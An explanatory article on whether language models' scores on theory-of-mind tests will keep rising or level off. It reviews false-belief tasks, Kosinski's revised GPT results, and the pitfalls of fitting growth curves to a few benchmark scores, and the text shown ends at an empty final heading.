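# Will language models' gains on theory-of-mind tests and other capability benchmarks continue or plateau?

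## What do theory-of-mind tests measure, and what would a plateau be?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested children for it since the early 1980s, mostly with short stories about a character who is mistaken about something. In recent years researchers have given language models the same kind of story, and newer models have scored higher than older ones. Whether these gains will continue or plateau depends partly on what the tests measure and partly on what would level off.

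A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Most developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies release new models every few months, and a "generation" is a larger step in one company's line, such as OpenAI's step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a theory-of-mind benchmark with 2,860 items, each consisting of a story and a multiple-choice question with one correct answer. One of its eight tasks uses stories about characters with mistaken beliefs. In others, the model has to work out what a hint means or whether a character has said something tactless.

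### Where the term comes from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in an article on chimpanzees. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do.

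In their experiment, as in later work on machines, a high score had more than one possible explanation. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four videotapes of a man trying to get at bananas beyond his reach. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that she understood what the man wanted and what he knew, but they conceded that she might instead have completed a familiar sequence of events or picked what she would have done herself.

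Psychologists call the underlying ability "competence" to distinguish it from the score. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

### False-belief tasks

A false-belief task is a short story in which a character believes something untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. The belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could answer correctly by describing the facts, without considering the character's mind.

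The best-known version is the unexpected-transfer task. In Leslie's (2000) description, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally wants the marble and believes it is still there. Most three-year-olds consistently answer "the box", whereas guessing would produce a mixture of answers. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) gives the usual name for this error, "reality bias". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years.

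The other common version is the unexpected-contents task, in which a container has a misleading label. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adapted it for language models. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without opening it. The model then completes two sentences, each in a fresh session. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of ___. The correct word is "popcorn", and this checks whether the model has followed the facts of the story. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ___. The correct word is "chocolate", because that is what Sam must think is inside.

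Several details of the set-up make it harder for a model to pass by using shortcuts. Kosinski had new stories written because the classic ones were probably in the models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. The popcorn story uses "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model can't find the answer by counting words. Each story also has a reversed version, with the chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label, to detect models that are merely biased toward one of the two words.

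### True-belief controls

A model could still pass by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. True-belief controls test for this by changing the stories just enough to make the character's belief correct. Kosinski used three for the popcorn bag story. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before she reads the label. In another, the label is accurate. In the third, a cousin phones Sam to tell her what is really in the bag, and she believes him. In the controls for the transfer stories, the character watches the object being moved, the character hears about the move afterwards, or the other person plays with the object and puts it back where it was.

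The table lists four shortcuts that don't involve tracking Sam's beliefs and shows whether each one gives the right answer about what she thinks is in the bag.

| Version of the story | Right answer | Name the real contents | Repeat the label | Assume Sam is wrong | Assume Sam is wrong unless she has looked inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | chocolate | fails | passes | passes | passes |
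| Open bag | popcorn | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Accurate label | popcorn | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Informed by cousin | popcorn | passes | fails | fails | fails |

Three of the four shortcuts pass the original false-belief story, but none passes all four versions. Kosinski therefore counted a task as solved only if a model completed both sentences correctly in all four versions and their reversals, for a total of 16 correct completions. A model choosing at random between the two words each time would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. The controls can only catch shortcuts that rely on the features they vary, and a sufficiently elaborate rule could pass them all. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers also disagree over whether a model has theory of mind if it gives the answers people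 give, or whether it must also reach them by a similar computation.

Researchers have the same disagreement about children. Around the age of four, when children begin to pass false-belief tasks, many start failing the true-belief controls, which look easier. The psychologist W. V. Fabricius argues that they use a rule much like the one in the last column of the table. They expect anyone who has seen everything to get it right and anyone who has missed something to get it wrong. On his account, children have no real concept of belief until they are six or seven. On the standard account, they have that concept at about four but fail the controls because they suspect a trick when asked something as trivial as where a person will look for an object that has obviously not moved.

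*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) tests the two explanations against each other. Its most informative condition has two characters in one story, one mistaken and one not, so that it makes sense to ask about both. A child following Fabricius's rule should get one of the two questions wrong, but children mostly got both right. Fabricius replied that the older children had pulled the average up, and that the four-and-a-half-year-olds did no better than chance. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) answers that he had included children who fail false-belief tasks. Among children who pass them, every age group got at least 75% right. This reply is reasonable, but it comes from one side of the dispute and rests on an analysis that the paper classes as exploratory. Forty years of work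 with children have not settled what passing the classic task shows, so there is little reason to expect the task to be clearer evidence about language models.

### Orders of belief

Stories can also ask what one person thinks another person thinks. Arslan and colleagues used a story in which every level of reasoning leads to a different answer:

- Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box.
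- Murat happens to pass the window and sees her do it. Ayla does not notice him.
- Later, when both are out, their mother finds the chocolate while cleaning and puts it in the TV stand.

The zero-order question, "Where is the chocolate?", concerns only the facts, and the answer is the TV stand. The first-order question, "Where will Murat look for it?", concerns one person's belief. The answer is the toy box, where he saw Ayla put it. The second-order question, "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?", concerns a belief about another belief. The answer is the drawer, because she does not know that he saw her.

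Children start to pass first-order tasks at about four and second-order tasks one to three years later. When Arslan and colleagues asked 72 five- and six-year-olds second-order questions, only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were the first-order answer (the toy box) and 29% were the real location. So most of these children took Murat's belief into account but failed at the second-order step. Scoring the answers only as right or wrong would not have shown this.

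The series continues to third and higher orders, though Premack and Woodruff thought that people become uncomfortable after about four steps. Tests can also become harder in other ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a sequence in which Western preschoolers usually come to understand first that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, that they can be ignorant of something, that they can hold false beliefs, and finally that they can feel one emotion while showing another.

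### Extrapolation and growth curves

Extrapolating a trend beyond the data requires choosing a curve, and two curves dominate discussions of AI progress.

In exponential growth, a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is time, e is about 2.718, and k is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every ln 2 / k units of time. A percentage score cannot grow like this for long because it cannot exceed 100%. A score of 20% that doubled every year would reach 160% after three years.

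The logistic curve, or S-curve, has a limit built in:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The time t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling and rises fastest. Growth speeds up until then and slows afterward. Long before the inflection point, the curve is almost exponential. With a ceiling of 100 and k = 1, its values at five, four and three time units before the inflection point are about 0.67, 1.80 and 4.74. The second value is about 2.7 times the first, and the third is about 2.6 times the second. A true exponential with the same k would multiply by 2.72 at each step.

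On a benchmark, L is at most 100%. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor. Blind guessing among four options scores about 25%, so a curve that starts from zero needs adjusting to fit these scores.

### Three things that can level off

A plateau is a lasting halt or marked slowing of growth. For theory-of-mind scores, the word can mean three different things.

The score on a single fixed test can level off, and it must eventually do so if models keep improving, because it cannot exceed the maximum. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

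Scores on successively harder tests can level off too. Once scores on one test are near the maximum, researchers move to a harder one, as they do with children. *Children's Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition* studied children aged 6 to 12. The researchers expected all of them to be at ceiling on first-order questions and looked for differences on second-order ones. If new models stopped improving well short of full marks on each harder test, that would be a more serious sign of a plateau than scores levelling off at 99%.

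Finally, the ability itself can stop growing. Researchers can only infer this from test scores, and the reliability of that inference depends on how well the tests measure the ability.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that ability rises by two units on some scale with each of five generations of a model. Suppose also that the chance of answering a question correctly follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, with ability minus the question's difficulty in place of k(t − t₀). The easy test has difficulty 0 and the hard test has difficulty 4.

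| Generation | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 5 | 8 | 99.97% | 98% |

Someone with only the easy test would see rapid progress up to the third generation and almost none afterwards. On a 40-question test, the last three generations would differ by less than one correct answer on average. Yet ability grows as much between generations three and five as between one and three, and the hard test shows this growth until its scores also approach the maximum.

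Scores on a fixed test can also keep rising without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure, if its questions leak into the training data.

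## How fast did reported theory-of-mind scores rise?

The main series of scores comes from Kosinski, who gave the same 40 false-belief tasks to eleven language models, from GPT-1 (June 2018) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Seven of the eleven solved none. GPT-3-davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 5% (two tasks). GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20% (eight tasks). GPT-4 solved 75% (thirty tasks). In this series, the rise from 5% to 75% took seventeen months.

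The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published these final figures in November 2024. The first version, which Kosinski posted in February 2023, had much higher scores for the older models, so the shape of the trend depends on which version one uses.

### Earlier versions of the study

| Model | First preprint, February 2023 | Revision, March 2023 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
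| GPT-3-davinci-001 (May 2020) | about 30% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | not tested | 95% | 75% |

The first preprint was Kosinski (2023), *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Each task in that version consisted of a false-belief story and its reversal, with three prompts per story, and a model had to complete all six prompts correctly to pass. That version had no true-belief controls.

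Kosinski did check for simpler explanations in other ways. He shuffled the words of one story 10,000 times to see whether davinci-003 was only reacting to how often each word appeared. It gave the correct set of answers for 11% of the shuffled copies, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. He also fed it, one sentence at a time, a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark later moves it to a box. The model's probability that John would look in the basket stayed high if Mark moved the cat in John's absence, but fell from 80% to 10% if Mark moved it in front of him. Kosinski concluded that larger and newer models performed better, and he saw no reason to expect a plateau soon.

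The final version differs mainly in that Kosinski corrected the stories, as reviewers recommended, and added the true-belief controls. Davinci-003 dropped from 90% to 60% with the corrected stories and then to 20% with the controls. The first drop occurred even though the tasks should have been easier to pass. The final version has only two prompts per story, so without the controls a model needed four correct completions per task instead of six. The corrected stories must have been harder for davinci-003, perhaps because the old wording contained cues to the answer.

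GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. This comparison is less clean because the first score is for the March 2023 version of the model and the second is for the June version, but the gap between davinci-003 and GPT-4 still grew from 5 percentage points to 55. Anyone extrapolating from the March revision's scores of 70%, 90% and 95% would have seen progress that looked like it was levelling off below 100%. The final scores of 5%, 20% and 75%, from nearly the same models, look like progress that is still speeding up.

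More controls could lower the scores again. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) discuss the final version in a letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They argue that Kosinski's controls exclude simple rules of thumb, but that researchers should also test other explanations, such as associative learning. They point out that animal researchers build their case gradually, from several kinds of evidence.

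Kosinski also took the children's scores from a different source in the final version. As a result, GPT-4's score of 75% matched the performance of six-year-olds, whereas a score of 70% had matched that of seven-year-olds in the first preprint. Kosinski noted, too, that the models had to solve several variants of each task, while children don't. Phrases such as "the level of a six-year-old" are therefore too imprecise to measure how fast models improved.

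### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

In the final version, a model fails a task if it gets any of the 16 completions wrong. If it gets each completion right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability p¹⁶. The table shows how the chance of solving a task changes as p rises steadily, under this rule and under the six-completion rule of the first preprint.

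| Single completions right | Tasks solved if 6 must be right | Tasks solved if 16 must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 26% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 19% |
| 95% | 74% | 44% |
| 99% | 94% | 85% |

A model whose accuracy on single completions rose from 60% to 80% would go from solving no tasks to solving about one in 40. If its accuracy then rose to 99%, it would solve most tasks.

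If we work backwards from task scores of 5%, 20% and 75%, about 83%, 90% and 98% of single completions were correct. The rise now looks steady, at seven or eight points per step. But errors fall from 17% to 10% and then to 2%, so the last step is still proportionally large. Even after this correction, whether there was a jump depends on the scale used.

The completions are not independent, though. A model that gets all the facts right but assumes that every character is mistaken would complete 10 of the 16 sentences correctly and solve no tasks. A model that assumes characters are mistaken unless they have looked inside the bag would complete 12 correctly on the popcorn task and still fail it. If its successor tracked beliefs properly, the task score would jump from 0% to 100% while the share of correct completions rose from 75% to 100%. That jump would reflect a real change in how the model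 solves the task.

Some stories are also harder than others, so errors tend to cluster in particular tasks. Davinci-003's scores are weak evidence of this. It solved 60% of the tasks without the controls. If it had passed each of the three controls at the same rate, independently, it would have solved 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the full tasks. It solved 20%, but the difference is only three tasks and could be due to chance.

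Unless we assume independence, we can't infer much about single completions from a task score. If davinci-003, which solved 20% of the tasks, made just one error in each of the others, 95% of its completions were right. If it guessed throughout the others, about 60% were right. For GPT-4, which solved 75%, the same two cases give 98% and 88%. Between the two models, the share of correct completions could therefore have risen by about three percentage points or by nearly thirty, and a count of correct completions would show which.

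### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps more generally. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that many of these jumps come from the scoring. In arithmetic, for instance, an answer usually counts as right only if every digit is right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

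Some jumps in test scores still appear under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and compared their test scores with how well they predicted text. On some tests, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of counting right answers.

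Schaeffer's argument closely fits Kosinski's scoring rule, although none of this work was about false-belief tasks. The rule probably explains much of why scores in his series rose so suddenly. It can't explain why the models improved at all, and model size doesn't either. By the estimates Kosinski used, the three davinci models and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo all have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and they scored 0%, 5%, 20% and 20%. BLOOM, an open model from July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, scored zero.

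### Higher-order beliefs

Two studies from 2024 did not use an all-or-nothing rule, and both also found a large difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Ten of the statements were about facts in the story, and ten were about first-order to fifth-order mental states. Street and colleagues call these orders 2 to 6 because they also count the reader's own mental state. They left the stories out of the paper to keep them out of training data.

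On the statements about mental states, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" every time and so got exactly half right. GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from the adults' score. Google's Flan-PaLM scored slightly lower than GPT-4. PaLM, which has the same number of parameters as Flan-PaLM but was not trained to follow instructions, did only somewhat better than chance, so part of the difference between models on this test came from instruction training.

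| Order of mental state | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Third | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Fourth | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Fifth | 93% | 71% | 82% |

The scores go up and down because there were only 14 statements at each order, so each one was worth seven points. Adults surely don't find fourth-order reasoning easier than third-order reasoning, even though they scored higher on it. Street and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the highest order, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test.

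The "adult" score is based on the majority answer to each statement, taken from 29,259 responses by people in the UK who each judged one statement. A majority is usually right more often than a typical individual, so the score GPT-4 matched may be higher than an average adult's.

### A wider set of tests

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave each of five established tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 15 separate chats. They compared the results with those of 250 people, about 50 per test. They also wrote new items for the four tests that were already public, in case the models had memorised the old ones.

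People and all three models scored at ceiling on the false-belief test, yet ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved only 20% of Kosinski's tasks. The results probably differ because Strachan and colleagues, unlike Kosinski, did not require models to pass true-belief controls as well. The GPT models did poorly when Strachan and colleagues altered the stories slightly, as the psychologist Tomer Ullman had done earlier.

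The other four tests left more room for improvement, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 relative to people on all of them:

- In the hinting test, which is about indirect requests, GPT-3.5 was level with people and GPT-4 scored higher.
- In the strange stories, which include misdirection, the result was the same.
- In the irony test, GPT-3.5 scored below people and GPT-4 above them.
- In the faux pas test, GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right, and GPT-4 did better but was still below people.

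Scores on the faux pas test can be misleading in either direction. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and says that they are horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The right answer is "no" for every story, so a model could get this question right by always answering "no". The GPT models correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but they usually answered that the story didn't give enough information about what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

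By contrast, LLaMA2-70B scored 100% in all but one of its 15 runs and beat the human participants, although it was the weakest model overall. After further experiments, Strachan and colleagues concluded that this success was illusory and that the model may have been biased toward saying that characters don't know things. The test couldn't detect such a bias because the correct answer was always "no".

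The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes another large collection of theory-of-mind tasks on which GPT-4 consistently scored about 10 percentage points below people.

### GPT-5 and the curse of knowledge

By 2025, at least one model had reached the ceiling on a harder version of the false-belief task. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot reports the experiment in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). It concerns the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let what they know affect their judgement of what others believe.

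In the story, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. While she is away, her sister moves it to a red container and rearranges all four containers in the room, leaving the red one where the blue one was. The model must estimate how likely Alice is to look first in each container, using percentages that add up to 100. In a second condition, the sister moves the violin to the purple container, which does not end up in the blue one's original place. In a third, the story specifies only that she moved it to "another container". Alice's belief is the same in all three conditions, while the information given to the model about the violin's location varies.

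Yongsatianchot ran 1,350 trials with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5, testing GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every condition and at every effort level. GPT-4o gave it about 77% when the story named the new container and 43% when it didn't. GPT-4o-mini gave it between 12% and 35%, and seemed to answer where the violin could be rather than where Alice would think it was. GPT-4o often made the same mistake, and sometimes assumed that Alice would go to where the blue container used to stand.

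This version of the task still separated GPT-4o from GPT-5, whereas GPT-3.5 had already reached the ceiling on the simpler stories that Strachan and colleagues used. But this version can't measure progress beyond GPT-5.

A good score here could mean accurate answers or humanlike ones. In the original experiment, by Birch and Bloom in 2007, adults put the chance that the character would look in the blue container at only 59–71%. Because they knew where the object was, they overestimated the chance that the character would look there by 11 points, and by another 15 when that container stood in the original place. GPT-5 showed no such bias, so its answers were more accurate than people's but less humanlike.

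Yongsatianchot then asked the models to predict what human participants would say. GPT-5 predicted that they would give the blue container 80–85%, which was too high. In 46–62% of its written reasoning on this question, depending on the level of effort, it mentioned research findings, such as that most people choose the original container. GPT-5 had evidently learned about such experiments in training, although most of the studies it referred to used two containers rather than four.

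## How far can a handful of scores be extrapolated?

Four of the scores in Kosinski's final series are above zero, which is enough to fit a line and estimate when models should reach 95%, but the estimate depends heavily on choices that the data don't determine. Kosinski extrapolated only in words, writing that future models would probably outperform people decisively on false-belief tasks and other tests of theory of mind. The fits below are new calculations from his published scores.

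### A line through four scores

A percentage can't rise in a straight line for long, so the scores first need converting to log-odds. If p is the share of tasks solved, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) has 1.10, and a score of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) has 2.94. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line on it:

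ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

Here k is the slope of the line and t₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%. The table shows the four scores and the values of the line fitted by ordinary least squares, converted back to percentages.

| Model | Release | Score | Log-odds | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | January 2022 | 5% | −2.94 | 4% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 20% | −1.39 | 23% |
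| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 20% | −1.39 | 40% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 75% | 1.10 | 55% |

The line rises by 0.20 log-odds a month, so the odds of solving a task double every three and a half months. It passes 50% in May 2023 and 95% around August 2024. The last two scores are each 20 percentage points off the line, one above it and one below.

A simple way to test such a line is to leave out the last score and see whether the others predict it. Without GPT-4, the slope falls to 0.12 and the line doesn't reach 95% until around January 2026. It predicts about 30% for June 2023, but GPT-4, released only three months after the last of the other three models, scored 75%.

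### The same method on the earlier scores

Kosinski posted seven versions of the study between February 2023 and November 2024. In the March 2023 version, which had no true-belief controls, the models from davinci-001 to GPT-4 scored 40%, 70%, 90% and 95%. A line through these scores reaches 50% in November 2020, two and a half years earlier than a line through the final scores. Changing how the tasks are scored therefore shifts the estimated date by more than the period the final four scores cover.

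Part of that gap comes from the choice of models. Davinci-001 scored zero in the final version, so it dropped out of the fit, and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo appears only in the final version. But fitting only the three models that scored above zero in both versions still gives 50% dates more than a year and a half apart, July 2021 and March 2023.

The hidden-score test also comes out differently on the March revision's scores. With GPT-4 left out, the line through them predicts 91% for it, and the reported score was 95%. The four-point miss is less than two tasks out of 40, but this was an easy test, because almost any forecast of further growth will land within a few points when scores are close to the maximum. In log-odds the miss was 0.6, against 1.9 on the final scores, so the method did better on the March scores, but by much less than the percentages suggest.

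### Scores of zero

A score of zero has no finite log-odds, so the seven models that solved no tasks in the final version can't go into the fit without adjustment. Leaving them out loses information, including BLOOM's score of zero in July 2022, six months after davinci-002 had solved two tasks.

A common remedy is to replace zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number. If we add davinci-001, with Kosinski's date of May 2020, and count it as solving half a task, the line reaches 95% around August 2025. If we count it as solving a tenth of a task, the date is December 2024. A score of zero out of 40 is compatible with either value and with much higher success rates, since a model that could solve 7% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving none of these 40.

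Logistic regression avoids the substitution by fitting the curve to the counts of solved and unsolved tasks. But it usually treats each model's attempt at each task as an independent trial, so it counts eleven models as 440 pieces of evidence about the trend.

### What the error bars cover

Kosinski's graph has 95% confidence intervals around the scores, which reflect chance in the choice of tasks. For GPT-4's 75% on 40 tasks, the usual formula gives about 62% to 88%. For davinci-002's two solved tasks, an exact calculation gives about 0.6% to 17%, a much wider range in log-odds. The line through all four scores would reach 95% in May 2024 if davinci-002 had solved one task instead of two, and in October 2024 if it had solved three.

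These intervals don't cover the choice of models, which matters more for a trend. Another four models from the same seventeen months could have given a different slope, even if tested on unlimited tasks. A rough estimate from the scatter of the four scores around the line puts the 95% interval for the slope at −0.13 to +0.52 log-odds a month. The interval includes zero, so the fit gives no latest date for reaching a score of 95%. These four scores alone don't establish a trend, although the seven zeros among mostly older models make one very plausible.

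Kosinski reports a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on his two types of task and takes it as a sign that the measurements are reliable. It does suggest that the ranking of the models doesn't depend on one type of task. But seven of the eleven models scored zero on both types, and the trend still rests on the same eleven models.

### One company's models

Even the interval for the slope assumes that the four models are independent, which they are not, because OpenAI made them all. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), three of them also descend from a single base model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had released for writing code. OpenAI made davinci-002 from it by supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers. For davinci-003 it introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model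 towards answers that people rate highly. It then optimised davinci-003 for chat to make gpt-3.5-turbo.

On this account, the two scores of 20% are closer to one observation than to two. If we count base models, the series has only two points, the GPT-3.5 family and GPT-4. A line always fits two points perfectly, so we can't estimate its error.

The family history also shows that release dates explain little. The score rose from 5% to 20% with a change of training method, then to 75% with a new model whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. A trend line against time combines the effects of size, data and training method, so it will continue only if future changes have about the same combined effect. Because the jump to 75% was so sudden, Pang and colleagues suspect that developers explicitly trained or engineered the newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, though they have no direct evidence.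 If they are right, the jump may have been a one-off gain, and projecting it forward would be a mistake.

Some of the dates are also doubtful. Kosinski lists davinci-001 under May 2020, the date he gives for all the GPT-3 models of that generation. But *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis* says OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-001 from the original davinci, so it must be newer. Dating it one year later would shift the 50% date calculated from the March revision's scores from November 2020 to August 2021.

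A larger and more varied sample would help with several of these problems. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five families. The study found that larger models were more sensitive to what a story implies about a character's knowledge. This is better evidence than Kosinski's series that the improvement isn't limited to OpenAI's models. But the study relates scores to model size, so a forecast by date would also need to predict how large future models will be.

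### Picking the record-holders

People who plot progress often keep only the models that set a new record. A line through records can't slope downwards, because a model that does worse never enters the series. Luck also raises records. If ten models each had a true success rate of 75%, their scores on 40 tasks would vary by chance, and the best would typically score about 85%. So if researchers test more models each year, the record will tend to rise even when the models are no better.

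ChatGPT-3.5-turbo only equalled the record in Kosinski's final series, and dropping it moves the 95% date from August 2024 up to March 2024. Keeping only record-setting models would also exclude BLOOM from the March revision, since it scored about 40% and came out more than two years after davinci-001's supposed release. Adding BLOOM to that revision's fit delays the 95% date from June 2023 to February 2024. Leaving BLOOM out is reasonable in a forecast for the best available model, but not in a claim about language models in general.

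### Retired models

Researchers would normally get a longer series of scores by giving old and new models the same improved test, but it is too late to do that for most of the models in this series. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that davinci-001, -002 and -003 would be unavailable from 4 January 2024. In *Function calling and other API updates*, it promised access to the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo only until 13 June 2024. Its *Deprecations* page schedules the June 2023 version of GPT-4, presumably the one Kosinski tested, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI adds that some customers may be able to arrange continued access to a retired model, but researchers can't count on that.

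This also limits the experiments that could explain the old scores. In their July 2025 letter, Pang and colleagues propose checking whether older models do much better on theory-of-mind tasks after training that leaves the model itself unchanged. But OpenAI had withdrawn the davinci models eighteen months earlier. Anyone with the hardware can still run BLOOM, but it solved none of the tasks.

### Why early scores can't reveal a ceiling

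All the lines above take for granted that scores will approach 100%. A plateau at a lower level would be a different logistic curve, and early scores say very little about which curve they belong to. The reason is in the equation for logistic growth:

growth per unit of time = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current score and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the last factor is close to 1, so growth depends almost entirely on k and y. The ceiling noticeably slows growth only once y is a fair fraction of L.

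The next table compares two invented curves. Both start at 1% and roughly double at each step at first, but one levels off at 50% and the other at 100%. The last two columns show how many of 40 tasks each curve predicts a model will solve.

| Step | Score, ceiling 50% | Score, ceiling 100% | Tasks, ceiling 50% | Tasks, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
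| 4 | 12.3% | 13.9% | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 28.3% | 39.3% | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 8 | 42.0% | 72.1% | 16.8 | 28.8 |
| 10 | 47.7% | 91.2% | 19.1 | 36.5 |

Up to step 4, the curves differ by less than one task, which is too small a difference to detect with a 40-task test. By step 10, they differ by 17 tasks.

Three perfectly precise early scores would be enough to determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show that this works only if the curve is known to be logistic. They construct S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, are identical at first, so even unlimited perfect measurements from that early stretch would not separate them. Assuming a logistic curve in such a case produces a definite ceiling that comes from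 the assumption rather than the data.

Their comparison with the spread of new technologies also applies to tests. The first people to adopt a product may differ from those who adopt it later, so early sales can be a poor basis for predicting how many people will eventually buy it. Likewise, the first tasks that models solve are presumably the easiest. If the remaining tasks require something different, rapid progress on the easy ones is little guide to where scores will level off.

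Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to predict a plateau that is too early and too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, when the number by September 2021 was at least ten times as high. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure permits, and noisier data make this worse. The review therefore advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, and it reports that some forecasters do not trust any estimate of the final level made before the midpoint. An S-curve that predicts scores will soon level off is thus weak evidence of a plateau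 unless the slowdown is already visible in the data.

Models may level off below the maximum score of 100%, for instance because some tasks are ambiguous. Kosinski points out that a model might fail a control involving a transparent container because it doesn't understand transparency. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80%, fitted in the same way, misses his four scores by 2, 8, 28 and 14 points. With a ceiling of 100%, the misses are 1, 3, 20 and 20 points. The 100% curve fits somewhat better, but four scores with errors of this size can't rule out the 80% curve, on which models never reach 95%. Only GPT-4's score lies above 50%, so nearly all the evidence about a ceiling comes from one model.

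### No rerun on newer models

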